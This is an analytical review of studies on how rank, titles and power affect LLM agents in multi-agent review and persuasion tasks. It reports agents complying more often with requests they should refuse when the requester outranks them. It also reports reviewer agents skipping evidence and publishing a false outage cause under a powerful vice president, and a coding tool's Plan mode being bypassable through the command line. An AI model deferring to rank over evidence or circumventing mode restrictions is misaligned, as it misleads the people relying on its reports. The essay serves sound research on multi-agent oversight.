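A senior agent's greater reluctance to change its position matters most in the second round of a review loop. If the author agent in the median example refuses the wrong objection and explains why its function is correct, a reviewer that considers this explanation should withdraw the objection, but one whose prompt says that its judgment takes precedence may repeat it. If the loop runs until the reviewer is satisfied, the author could then face the same objection several times. The author's yield rate for a single objection does not measure this repetition.

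### High-status and low-status persuaders

In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) let ranked agents argue in full sentences. They built 14 pairs of occupations in which one outranks the other, such as principal and teacher, editor-in-chief and associate editor, or lead developer and junior developer. Each agent also had a short personal description, such as being a history teacher who sympathises with the Whig party. Human annotators saw a difference in status in 96.5% of the pairs they checked.

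For the persuasion test, Vijjini and colleagues took the first two turns of dialogues from an existing dataset, in which one speaker makes a case and the other resists. In one dialogue, the persuader argues that autonomous vehicles reduce accidents, and the listener asks what happens if the technology fails. The agents then continued the conversation for up to 15 turns. The higher-ranking agent was the persuader in one condition, and the lower-ranking agent was the persuader in the other. A third model, GPT-5, judged whether the listener had been at least partly convinced, and its judgments matched those of human annotators in about 80% of a sample.

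The table shows how often the persuader succeeded. The last column gives the range of the gap in the appendix, which reports results after 5, 10 and 15 turns.

| Model | Lower-ranking persuader | Higher-ranking persuader | Gap (points) | Gap in the appendix (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 6.1 | 5.7–6.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 5.9 | 5.1–5.9 |
| Phi-3-Med | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4 | 5.8–6.4 |
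| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 1.6 | 5.2–5.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 3.7 | 5.9–6.4 |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 2.5 | 2.8–3.0 |

Every model was more persuasive when it held the higher rank. Most attempts at persuasion failed at either rank, so the gaps are small in absolute terms. But a gap of 6 percentage points on a base of about 20% means that the boss succeeded roughly 30% more often than the subordinate.

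Vijjini and colleagues report that larger models were less affected. Within model families, the gap fell from 6.1 to 1.6 points between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, from 4.7 to 1.8 between Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B, and from 4.1 to 3.3 between Mistral 7B and 24B. In the appendix, however, the 70B Llama model has a gap of more than 5 points at every stage of the conversation, almost the same as the 8B model's. GPT-4.1's gap is also much larger there. Of the larger models in the table, only GPT-5 has a small gap in both places. The evidence that larger models defer less to rank is therefore weak, and Mammen and colleagues' results on medical titles showed no clear trend with size either.

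The design also does not show which agent the rank affects. When the persuader is the boss, the listener is the subordinate, so each comparison changes both ranks at once. Subordinates may have been easier to convince, or bosses harder, as the senior agent was in Barkett's film-review experiment. A condition with two agents of equal rank would show which. The persuader also wrote its own lines after the opening turns, so the message was not fixed.

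The test partly resembles a review, since the listener starts with its own view and hears arguments against it, and the two agents can answer each other. However, the topics are matters of opinion, such as space exploration and school budgets, so the test can't show whether a listener gave way to a good argument or to the speaker's rank. Persuasion rates were highest after five turns and declined slightly after that, and for most models the gap between the ranks also narrowed a little. A review loop often lasts only one or two exchanges, which is when rank mattered most in this test.

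Rank changed other behavior too. Vijjini and colleagues had one agent ask another for something a model should refuse, and the listener complied 2 to 4 points more often when the requester had the higher rank. In collaborative tasks, the higher-ranking speakers on the GPT models and Llama said "we" more and "I" less, as human leaders do. The difference was largest for GPT-4.1. An author agent could in principle infer a reviewer's rank from such wording even if its own prompt doesn't mention the rank.

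Vijjini suggests in Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* that the models copy the dynamics of the human conversations in their training data. Mario Giulianelli, a computational linguist at University College London who was not involved, points out in the same article that lower-status people sometimes gain influence by mirroring the other person's words. Nobody has tested whether a junior agent can do the same to a senior one. Junior agents succeeded 16 to 25% of the time in the persuasion test, so rank did not fully determine the outcome.

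### When a senior agent meets a majority below it

In many agent systems, a senior agent reads several juniors' reports and makes the decision. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, found that juniors can often sway the senior agent, which we would not expect if a high rank made an agent hold its position.

Xie and colleagues' main test simulates peer review at the ICLR conference. An agent acting as area chair reads a submission, four reviews and the submitters' reply, and recommends whether to accept the paper. A program chair then reads the same material and the recommendation, and makes the final decision. The papers are real, but they had a model write the reviews. Three reviews were vague enough to fit almost any paper and argued against the conference's actual decision. The fourth cited specific content from the paper and supported that decision. This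 setup tests whether the chairs weigh the arguments, which should lead them to give the fourth review extra attention, or follow the majority.

Across eight models and 118 papers, the chairs sided with the vague majority in 48% of decisions. Claude Opus 5 did so least often (20%) and GLM-5.3 most often (71%), with GPT-5.6 Sol in between (51%). Some of these decisions may have been sound, because the conference's decision is not always right and a chair could reach the opposite view by reading the paper. To allow for this, Xie and colleagues also ran the chairs with the paper alone. The chairs then disagreed with the conference's decision 31% of the time, so the vague reviews added roughly 17 percentage points. The increase was zero for Claude Opus 5 and 47 points for GLM-5.3.

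The chairs were swayed by what the reviews argued and how many of them agreed. Removing all numerical scores lowered the rate by only 3 points. In a smaller test with 30 papers and four models, the chairs followed a vague majority in 28% of decisions when it was two to one, 53% when it was three to one, and 62% when it was four to one. A senior agent that can resist one junior may therefore still give way to several. If those juniors run on the same model, their agreement is weak evidence, since they are likely to make the same mistakes.

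Rank also had little effect at the top of the chain. The program chair is senior to the area chair and had all the same documents, but it made the decision the area chair recommended in 933 of 944 cases. When a longer prompt told the program chair to decide independently and override recommendations that merely tallied votes, the two still agreed in 891 of 939 cases. The longer prompts, which spelled out both chairs' duties, did reduce the share of decisions that followed the vague majority to 28%. This was below the 34% of decisions that differed from the historical one when chairs with the same prompts saw only the paper. The longer prompts also made the chairs somewhat more likely to disagree with the majority in general. When a specific majority argued for the historical decision, agreement with it fell from 99% to 91%.

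These results may differ from those of the film-review experiment because the agents formed their views at different points. The senior that resisted changing its rating had committed to it before seeing the junior's. The chairs read the reviews before they formed a view, so they had no earlier answer to defend. This suggests that a title makes an agent hold on to an answer it has already given, but does less to make it independent while it is still deciding. A senior reviewer that writes its assessment before reading junior reviewers' comments might therefore resist them better than one that reads the comments first. This is only a hypothesis, because the two studies used different models and tasks, but it is easy to test.

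Xie and colleagues also gave agents the role of a judge. Each agent read excerpts of both sides' arguments in a real United States Supreme Court case, together with a correct case record, and wrote a ruling. One side's lawyer misstated a procedural fact, such as what the lower court had decided. The judge repeated the false fact in only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings. Human annotators checked a sample and confirmed only 5 of its 15 suspected repetitions, so the true rate may be lower. The models could look the fact up in the record, and may also have remembered the case from training. No majority supported the error, so the test doesn't show that the title "judge" protects an agent from pressure from subordinates. It does suggest that agents seldom adopt a subordinate's claim when they can easily check it.

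More capable models were not always more independent. Among the eight models, GLM-5.3 ranked third on a general capability index but followed the vague majority most often. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ranked sixth but followed it less often than every model except Claude Opus 5.

### Announced leaders and flat teams

Every chair in the peer-review test had a senior title, so the test can't show whether the title affected how often they followed the majority. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also cite experiments by Anthropic in which adding a "CEO hierarchy" to the prompts of agents building games "did not make much difference".

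*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) compared ranked teams with unranked ones. Each team had five agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one condition, an agent's prompt began "You are the leader of this team" and told it to instruct members, evaluate their work and make final decisions, and the others knew who the leader was. In another, all five were equal team members. In a third, a hidden coordinator edited the team's messages while the others believed that everyone was equal.

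Announcing a rank most clearly affected how much the agents wrote. In discussions of an ethical dilemma, announced leaders wrote on average 195 more words than each of their workers, whereas hidden coordinators wrote 162 fewer than each of theirs. Workers under an announced leader also wrote about 100 fewer words than members of equal teams. Some of this may not be due to rank, because the leader also had to summarise the discussion at three points, and its cooperative leader persona may have made it talkative.

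Fukui's main measure, an index combining the share of private messages with counts of certain protective and sexual words, did not differ reliably between teams with an announced leader and equal teams (p = .264). In a second task, the teams reviewed a software specification with three planted errors, and all 125 teams found at least one. Because the results were so close to perfect, the task could not show whether a leader's rank helped or hurt the review.

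None of these measures records whether a worker changed its view to match the leader's, so the experiment can't show whether the workers deferred. The word counts do suggest another way rank could matter. An agent that talks more presents more of its own arguments to the others, so it could gain influence even if they ignored its title.

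## Titles compared with real power over the other agent

Fukui's announced leaders had a title, but their prompts also gave them the final decision, so either could explain their influence. Barkett's "senior expert" could not overrule the junior trainee. Comparing a title with real power requires a description of power that does not depend on an agent's name.

### Assigned authority

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) defines a participant's authority by what the system lets it do. Each participant, human or model, has an "authority signature" that covers the operations it may perform, the binding decisions it may make, the resources these apply to, and any approval relations with others. In the paper's example, a bank's case handler can pay a client directly. In a stricter bank, the handler can only request a payment and a payment reviewer can only approve it, so each has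 a narrower signature. Job titles are not part of a signature, so a "senior reviewer" and a "reviewer" with the same permissions have the same authority under this definition.

Chen and colleagues then work out which groups of participants can bring about an outcome, such as paying the client. They count only groups that need every one of their members. In the first bank the handler alone is such a group, and in the stricter one the handler and the reviewer form it together. A participant's authority is an average over a list X of outcomes:

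$$a(p) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\frac{1}{d(p,x)}$$

Here d(p, x) is the size of the smallest such group for outcome x that includes participant p, and the term is zero if no group includes p. In the approval mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the assistant can bring about 318 of 599 listed outcomes alone and 279 only together with the user. Its score is therefore (318 + 279/2)/599, or 0.764. In Full Access mode it can bring about every listed outcome alone, so its score is 1.

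The same calculation gives advisory and approving reviewers different scores. Suppose the outcome is that a draft ships. An advisory reviewer scores zero, whatever its title, because no group needs it to ship the draft. If the program requires the reviewer's approval, neither the author nor the reviewer can ship the draft alone, and each scores one half.

Labels on whole systems can mislead in the same way. OpenCode, another coding tool, has a Plan mode that stops the main agent from using the ordinary file editor. The agent can still change files through the command line, and Chen and colleagues found that Plan and the normal Build mode reach the same 537 outcomes, each through a single participant. In Google's Gemini CLI, Model Review gives a second model real power. Switching it on makes that model's approval necessary for all but 11 of 552 outcomes, and in the default mode it raises the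 average number of participants an outcome needs from 1.86 to 2.84.

The measure records who can bring about an outcome, not how often they do, so it misses influence that works through another agent's judgment. An advisory reviewer with a score of zero effectively decides everything if the author accepts every objection. Xie and colleagues' program chairs had the final decision but almost always adopted the area chair's recommendation. An agent can also have power over a colleague rather than over the work, like a manager who writes the colleague's performance review.

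### A vice president blames a vendor

In the authority experiment by Ma and colleagues, the usual roles are reversed. The reporter whose claim is under review has power over the colleague reviewing it, and the reviewer may give way. Only the reviewer publishes the official account, so the reporter has no direct control over the result. The nearest parallel in a review loop is an author agent deciding whether to check an objection from an agent that will later grade the author.

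Every episode concerns the same 47-minute outage in a payments system. An internal deployment had cut the available database connections from 200 to 20, but the reporter blames an outside vendor. The reviewer can see five records, including a deployment log, an error log and the vendor's status page, but only if it asks. The internal errors began about two minutes before the vendor's first error. On its status page, the vendor attributes its trouble to abnormal retry traffic from a partner, which points back to the company. A false answer would matter because the contract pays compensation only for outages that the vendor caused.

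Checking has a price, and the price depends on whether the reporter has power over the reviewer.

| Reviewer's action | Time | Career-risk points, reporter has power | Career-risk points, reporter has no power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact the reporter | 10 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| Open a restricted record | 20 minutes | 1 | 0 |
| Publish a correction | 10 minutes | 2 | 0 |
| File a formal dissent | 20 minutes | 4 | 1 |

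The reviewer has 30 minutes to close the incident and may open at most two records. Opening one record and publishing a correction takes the full 30 minutes, and carries a penalty of three career-risk points if the reporter has power. Opening a second record means missing the deadline.

In the main study, four reporters gave the same wrong conclusion in identical words: a vice president (VP) of engineering who controlled the reviewer's staffing and performance ratings, a senior legal counsel, an engineering intern and an agent with no label. Ten models played a reviewer in each of four jobs (site reliability engineer, support lead, legal counsel and report writer). Each combination of model, job and reporter ran three times, for 120 episodes per reporter and 480 in all. The reviewer recorded a private assessment before and after investigating, then published its report. It chose its answers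 from fixed lists, so a program could score them without a judge model.

| Reporter | Reviewer opened no record | Public report blamed the vendor | Reviewer privately wrong despite opening a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| VP with power | 26 of 120 | 24 of 120 (20.0%) | 18.1% |
| Senior legal counsel | 9 of 120 | 8 of 120 (6.7%) | 18.0% |
| Engineering intern | 3 of 120 | 2 of 120 (1.7%) | 21.4% |
| No label | 4 of 120 | 5 of 120 (4.2%) | 16.4% |

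The VP's claim succeeded about twelve times as often as the intern's, a difference of 18.3 points (p = 3 × 10⁻⁶), but the VP differed from the intern in both title and power. The legal counsel is a closer test of title alone, because counsel had high professional standing but no power over engineering staff. Counsel's claim succeeded 5.0 points more often than the intern's, a difference of six episodes that could be chance (p = 0.11). The difference between counsel and the unlabeled agent was 2.5 points (p = 0.55). A legal title may also carry little weight in a dispute about database connections, so a title from a relevant field might have a larger effect.

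### How power changed the reports

Nearly all the false reports came from reviewers that had not looked at the evidence. In 42 of the 480 episodes the reviewer opened no record, and in 37 of those it published the false cause. In the other 438 it opened at least one, and published the false cause in only 2 (0.46%). The chance of a false report can be split accordingly:

$$P(\text{blame}) = P(\text{no record})\,P(\text{blame} \mid \text{no record}) + P(\text{record})\,P(\text{blame} \mid \text{record})$$

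For the VP this gives 0.217 × 0.885 + 0.783 × 0.011, or 0.20. If reviewers had skipped the records for the VP only 2.5% of the time, as they did for the intern, the formula would give about 0.03. By this estimate, about nine-tenths of the difference between the VP and the intern comes from reviewers skipping the records more often for the VP.

Reviewers rarely published against their own private assessment, doing so in 2 of the 120 VP episodes and 1 of the other 360. They also opened fewer records in the VP's episodes, 140 compared with 178 to 182 for each of the other reporters. Most of the difference came from less frequent opening of the record that would have settled the question.

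The calculation assumes that checking the record would have protected the reviewers that skipped it as well as it protected the others. This is uncertain because the models chose whether to check, and those ready to take the VP's word may have seen less reason to do so. Some of the 42 may also have tried to check, since the log search matched literal text and a search with the wrong words counted as no check. Ma and colleagues later tested a workflow that requires an evidence check.

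Reviewers that opened a record were still privately wrong 18.5% of the time, and they almost never blamed the vendor in public. The private error rate was about the same for all four reporters, so it probably reflects the difficulty of the incident.

Skipping the records also made the reviewers look efficient. They closed the VP's incidents in 35.9 minutes on average, compared with 43 to 44 minutes for the other reporters. They missed the deadline in 54% of the VP's episodes and in 67 to 71% of the others. The VP condition also had the most false reports, so speed alone would be a poor measure of the reviewers' performance.

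Six of the ten models blamed the vendor at least once when the VP did. Two of them, Grok 4.20 Reasoning (8 of 12 episodes) and DeepSeek V3.2 (6 of 12), accounted for 14 of the 24 false reports. GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 never blamed the vendor. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 each made fewer false reports than the earlier version in the study, so newer models may resist this kind of pressure more. But 12 episodes per model is weak evidence, and the study included no Anthropic model.

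The VP affected the report writer more than the other three reviewer jobs. The report writer's job is to produce a document, which might make it more likely than an engineer to accept the cause without question. Ma and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Title and power varied separately

In a follow-up, Ma and colleagues independently varied the reporter's title (VP or engineer) and its power over the reviewer, while keeping the reporter's name, field and false claim the same. Three models each played two reviewer jobs twice per condition, for 12 episodes per condition and 48 in all.

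| Episodes out of 12 | VP, power | VP, no power | Engineer, power | Engineer, no power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened any record | 8 | 9 | 7 | 10 |
| Published the vendor as the cause | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Published any wrong cause | 6 | 3 | 7 | 4 |

Reviewers published a wrong cause in 13 of the 24 episodes where one agent had real power over the other and in 7 of the 24 without it, a difference of 25.0 percentage points. The error rate was 8.3 points lower with a VP (9 of 24) than with an engineer (11 of 24). Power had the same effect under both titles. Reports blamed the vendor, a narrower measure, 16.7 points more often with power and equally often under both titles.

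The result for power falls short of the usual threshold for significance. Ma and colleagues matched each episode that included power with one that didn't, keeping the model, reviewer job, title and repetition the same. In 16 of the 24 pairs, the outcomes were the same. In the other eight, the outcome was worse with power seven times and better once. If power made no difference, each of those eight pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur with probability 2 × (1 + 8)/2⁸, or 0.07. The main study makes an effect of power more believable, since the VP's advantage there was far too large to be chance, although that VP also had a title.

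The estimate for the title is small but very uncertain. If the 48 episodes were independent, a 95% interval would run from roughly −36 to +19 points, so the data are compatible with a title that raised errors by 15 points. The follow-up gives some reason to think that power matters, but it does not measure the effect of titles precisely.

The 25-point average also depends on the choice of models. Ma and colleagues chose DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.20 Reasoning because both had been sensitive to the VP in the main study, and added GPT-5.6 Terra as a robust comparison. Power raised the error rate by 50 points in DeepSeek V3.2 and 25 in Grok, but had no effect on the rate in GPT-5.6 Terra, which opened a record and named the right cause in all 16 of its episodes. A different set of three models could have averaged near zero.

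The no-power conditions may also understate the effect of a title in ordinary use, because the reviewer's context included a clause stating that the other agent had no power over it. A prompt that merely calls an agent "senior reviewer" has no such clause, and a model may assume that a senior colleague has some say over its future. If titles work partly by suggesting power, an extra condition with a title and no statement about power would measure that part of their effect.

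There are other reasons not to apply these numbers to a review loop. All 528 episodes used one incident, and the reporter was always wrong, so the experiment gives a yield rate only for invalid claims. Power might also make reviewers accept true claims without checking, which would look like good performance. Checking was also slow, since one record took two-thirds of the time allowed, whereas the author of the median function can quickly run it on the list 1, 2, 3. Power might do less harm in that case, though an author agent with a tight budget of steps or tokens would face a similar trade-off.

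Like the title, the power in this experiment was partly words. The reviewer read that the VP controlled its staffing and ratings, and the program added points to a ledger, but the model lost nothing when the episode ended. The follow-up therefore compares the effect of a title with that of a stated threat and a visible penalty. An agent that could actually shut down or replace its reviewer might have a different effect.

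### Reviewers that can rewrite the work

A reviewer that can change the work directly does not need the author to defer to it. LeadDev's *Your AI-coding agents might need an org chart* (2026) described an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 solved 91.4% of programming tasks alone, but only 82.8% after a second coding agent, Codex GPT-5.5, had reviewed its work. The article attributed the drop to giving the wrong agent "the authority to rewrite the first one's work".

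The experiment in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent competitive programming problems with hidden tests. One model wrote a Python solution. A reviewer, which could not run code, then read the problem and the draft and returned either the original program or a corrected version as the final one. The writer never saw the review. Each of the two models reviewed its own drafts and the other's.

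Xiang and colleagues counted the drafts that each reviewer fixed and spoiled. We can use these counts to calculate the share of wrong drafts that each reviewer fixed and the share of correct drafts that it spoiled.

| Writer | Reviewer | Pass rate before review | Wrong drafts fixed | Right drafts broken | Pass rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Codex | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% |
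| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% |
| Codex | Claude | 71.6% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% |
| Codex | Codex | 71.6% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% |

If a share p of drafts is right, and the reviewer fixes a share f of the wrong ones and breaks a share b of the right ones, the pass rate changes by

$$(1-p)f - pb$$

Review therefore helps only when p is below f/(f + b). With the rates in the first row, this threshold is about 71%, well below the 91.4% of Claude's drafts that were right. With the rates in the third row, it is about 93%, so Claude could have improved the work of a much better writer than Codex. These thresholds are rough because the first rests on only ten wrong drafts and both rates would change with the kind of mistakes a writer makes.

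Claude and Codex reviewed under the same prompt, which begins "You are an expert code reviewer", so a title can't explain why one reviewer helped and the other did harm. Every reviewer could also replace the draft, and no condition had Codex send its objections to Claude and let Claude decide what to do. LeadDev's account of the loss as a matter of authority therefore goes beyond what the experiment tested. Codex judged Claude's drafts poorly, and the right to rewrite let it act on those judgments unchecked. An author with the final say would have done just as badly if it had accepted every objection, but would have lost nothing if it had recognised and rejected the 13 harmful changes.

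The instructions may have encouraged rewriting, because the reviewer always had to produce a final program and never separately decided whether to intervene. In one problem about medians over a moving window, Claude's draft kept the numbers in a sorted list and passed. Codex replaced it with a version built on heaps, which failed. Xiang and colleagues think that Codex tended to discard a design when in doubt, while Claude usually kept the design and repaired one part, but they did not measure how often each happened. At least one of Claude's successful reviews required little judgment, since it only removed formatting marks that had kept the program from being read.

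The evidence that Codex's review did harm comes from 16 tasks whose result changed, with an adjusted p-value of 0.046. Each pairing ran once, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs. The final pass rates of the two mixed pairings did not differ significantly, so Xiang and colleagues don't claim that one order beats the other as a complete pipeline. They also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of who reviews whom from the gap in skill, because Claude had a higher solo pass rate.

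Xiang told LeadDev that, as with people, "you want someone more senior reviewing the work", and compared the harmful pairing to a junior engineer rewriting a principal engineer's code. "Senior" there means more capable, as measured by the solo pass rates, but a prompt can give that label to either model. Calling Codex the senior reviewer would not have raised its pass rate to Claude's, and might have worsened the results if Claude had made the decision.

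Xiang and colleagues changed the reviewer but not its rights, while Ali applied different override rules to the same written audit. The rules determined which proposals a reviewer could change, but whether a change repaired or damaged a proposal depended on the reviewing model. The rates of repair and damage varied so much between two models and two artificial task domains that no rule was best in every case. When Ali also showed the reviewer an explicit menu of actions, one of the two models stopped damaging correct proposals but began to decline useful interventions.

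Some newer models would be risky to give a veto. In the review experiment in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, GPT-6 Astra rejected 58.4% of correct implementations and 59.6% of wrong ones, so it barely distinguished between them. With a veto, it would block more than half of the correct work. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected only 7.8% of the correct implementations but also only 23.0% of the wrong ones, so it would let most of the bad work pass. An author agent that kept the final decision could refuse many of Astra's mistaken rejections if it checked them against its code.

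## Whether the title outweighs the content of the critique

A title outweighs content only if an invalid objection from a "senior reviewer" is accepted more often than a valid one from a plain "reviewer". A title can do damage even when this isn't the case, because an author may still favor valid objections but accept many more invalid ones than it would without the title.

### The two-by-two experiment

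A direct experiment keeps each objection's wording fixed, changes only the title from "reviewer" to "senior reviewer", and includes both valid and invalid objections. The experimenter first runs tests to sort the author agent's drafts into right and wrong, then prepares one objection per draft and confirms whether it is valid. The author agent revises its draft or refuses. The draft should appear as the agent's own earlier message, because the models in Batra and colleagues' study favoured text presented that way. Running the tests again on the returned draft shows whether a change repaired it, broke it or made no difference.

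The invalid objections have to be mistakes that real reviewers make, like the off-by-one claim about the median function. If they are absurd, the author will reject them under any title, and the title's effect will look weak. The effect of the title is fairly easy to measure because the same objection appears under both titles. But the decisive comparison is between invalid objections to correct drafts and valid objections to incorrect drafts, which the experimenter can't pair, so the sample has to be large. If the author yields to about half the objections, detecting a 10-point difference in yield rates between these groups would take about 400 objections in each.

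Literature searches found no experiment with all four groups and an author revising its own work. Chang and Geng varied the critic's tone instead of its title, Choi and colleagues used questions with no right answer, and Ma and colleagues used a reporter that was always wrong.

### Disagreement with and without an expert label

The closest experiment is in Tang and Lin's *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026). They gave models yes/no questions about medical abstracts, scientific claims and contracts, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. After a model answered, they told it that another assistant had given the opposite answer and asked it to reconsider using only the excerpt. In one version the other assistant was anonymous, and in another the prompt added that it "is specialized in" the relevant field.

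Each question has only two possible answers, so the disagreement is a valid objection when the model's first answer was wrong and an invalid one when it was right. This gives all four groups. Five models answered up to 1,989 questions each, and four newer models answered up to 250 each under a somewhat different prompt. The table shows how often each model changed its answer.

| Model | Anonymous, valid | Anonymous, invalid | Expert label, valid | Expert label, invalid |
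|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.6% | 10.0% | 28.2% | 16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.1% | 22.0% | 26.1% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 12.6% | 22.6% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7% | 10.1% | 62.0% | 15.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.8% | 8.0% | 65.6% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 14.8% | 5.8% | 22.2% | 12.6% |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.0% | 4.0% | 16.0% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.0% | 3.0% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
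| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.5% | 1.8% | 14.8% | 1.4% |

Two of the nine models gave way more often to invalid disagreement labeled as coming from an expert than to valid disagreement without the label, but neither result is good evidence that the label outweighs content. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted invalid disagreement more often than valid disagreement even when the source was anonymous. The label helped it tell the two apart, raising its acceptance rate by 10 points for valid disagreement and by about 1 point for invalid. Gemini 3.6 Flash's rates for valid disagreement are based on about two dozen wrong answers, of which it changed none without the label and three with it.

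GPT-5.6 Terra came close to the line, but it had only 27 wrong answers to change. GPT-4o-mini, with far more data, also came fairly close. The label raised its acceptance of valid and invalid disagreement by almost the same amount, nearly 7 points each, so it distinguished them about as well as before. Its accuracy was still 5.2 points lower than with the anonymous version. Because 87% of its first answers were right, the label made it lose about 6 correct answers per 100 questions and gain less than one.

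Those disagreements came without reasons. In a second test, Tang and Lin had GPT-4o-mini write a two-sentence argument for each answer. The anonymous and expert-labeled assistants gave the same argument, so the prompts differed only in the sentence about expertise. The label still led three older models to change their answers 4.4 to 5.6 points more often. For the four newer models, the increase was 1.2 to 2.4 points, which was not significant for any single model but was significant for the four combined (2.0 points, 95% interval 0.7 to 3.3).

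The four groups for this second test can be calculated from the changes that Tang and Lin report. With GPT-4o-mini, for example, the label produced 12 more changed answers over 249 questions and 12 fewer correct answers, so the whole net increase in changes was in answers that had been right. The table leaves out Gemini 3.6 Flash, which gave no usable reply to some questions.

| Model, same argument from both sources | Anonymous, valid | Anonymous, invalid | Expert label, valid | Expert label, invalid |
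|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 22.8% | 66.7% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.2% | 19.7% | 57.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.3% | 11.6% | 33.3% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.1% | 8.1% | 14.8% | 9.9% |
| Grok 4.5 | 28.0% | 8.0% | 28.0% | 9.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.5% | 2.7% | 22.2% | 5.0% |

The title does not outweigh the content in any of the six models. The label raised acceptance of invalid arguments by 1 to 5 points. When the source was anonymous, the gap in acceptance between valid and invalid arguments was 16 to 44 points in five of the models and 3 points in GPT-5.6 Terra. The rates for valid arguments are rough because each comes from only 21 to 33 questions, so one changed answer moves it by 3 to 5 points. But only a very unlucky sample would hide a label effect as large as the content effect in GPT-4o-mini.

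The result extends the work of Bajaj and Tiganj, whose experts were all human, to AI assistants. An assistant described as a specialist also sways other models, though only slightly when it gives a reason.

The experiment still differs from a review loop in several ways. In the test with arguments, the model did not see its first answer as its own earlier message, so it had no work to defend. The label named a field rather than a rank, and the other assistant offered a rival answer rather than a review. The evidence was also a short excerpt in the model's context. An author agent with a thousand lines of code might find an objection harder to check and rely more on who made it.

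### How much a title should count

A model that gives extra weight to a title isn't necessarily making a mistake. An example with invented numbers shows when the extra weight is justified. An author agent writes 100 drafts, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer objects to 12 of the wrong drafts and to 10 of the 80 right ones. The author can't yet tell which objections are valid, but Bayes' rule gives the probability that a draft is wrong once the reviewer has objected to it:

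$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{objection}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.125 \times 0.8} = \frac{12}{22} \approx 55\%$$

Before the reviewer objected, the probability that the draft was wrong was 20%. The objection raises that probability because the reviewer objects to wrong drafts 4.8 times as often as to right ones (60% against 12.5%).

Suppose the developer now renames this agent "senior reviewer" and changes nothing else. It still objects to the same 12 wrong drafts and the same 10 right ones, so the probability stays at 55% and the new title should have no effect on the author. In general, with T for the title and O for the objection,

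$$\frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid O, T)}{P(\text{right} \mid O, T)} = \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})} \times \frac{P(O \mid \text{wrong}, T)}{P(O \mid \text{right}, T)}$$

if the developer assigns titles without regard to which drafts are wrong. The title can change the answer only through the last fraction, which describes how well reviewers with that title separate wrong drafts from right ones. If senior reviewers in this system objected to 16 of the wrong drafts and only 4 of the right ones, that fraction would be 16 instead of 4.8. The probability that the draft is wrong would then be 16/20, or 80%, and the author would be right to take a senior reviewer's objection more seriously.

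The title also matters less once the author has checked the objection. Suppose the author runs a test that is 50 times as likely to fail on a wrong draft as on a right one, and it fails. The probability that the draft is wrong is then about 98% with the ordinary reviewer and 99.5% with the better one, so the author should revise in both cases.

Tang and Lin also point out that an expert label can rationally influence a model if it carries information about reliability. In their experiment it carried none, because the program always supplied the opposite answer, but the models could not know that. The models did respond to information about reliability. When the prompt added that the specialist had answered similar questions correctly in the past, Grok 4.5 changed its answer in 12.0% of cases, up from 8.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.0%, up from 4.6%.

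### What giving way costs

The same invented drafts show what the author gains or loses by yielding. Assume that 80% of accepted valid objections lead to a working fix and that every accepted invalid objection breaks the draft. If V is the number of valid objections, I the number of invalid ones, f the share of accepted valid objections that lead to a fix, and y the yield rate for each kind, then

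$$\text{net gain} = V f\, y_{\text{valid}} - I\, y_{\text{invalid}}$$

With V = 12, I = 10 and f = 0.8, four author agents would fare as follows.

| Author agent (invented figures) | Yield rate, valid | Yield rate, invalid | Drafts fixed | Drafts broken | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every objection | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sees "reviewer" | 0.7 | 0.3 | 6.7 | 3.0 | +3.7 |
| Sees "senior reviewer" | 0.8 | 0.7 | 7.7 | 7.0 | +0.7 |
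| Accepts every objection | 1 | 1 | 9.6 | 10.0 | −0.4 |

The author accepts invalid objections from a reviewer with the grand title exactly as often as valid ones from a reviewer with the plain title, so the title only matches the content in influence. Even so, the grand title loses the author three drafts, or four-fifths of the review's benefit. A developer who waited for proof that titles outweigh content before acting would have accepted that loss.

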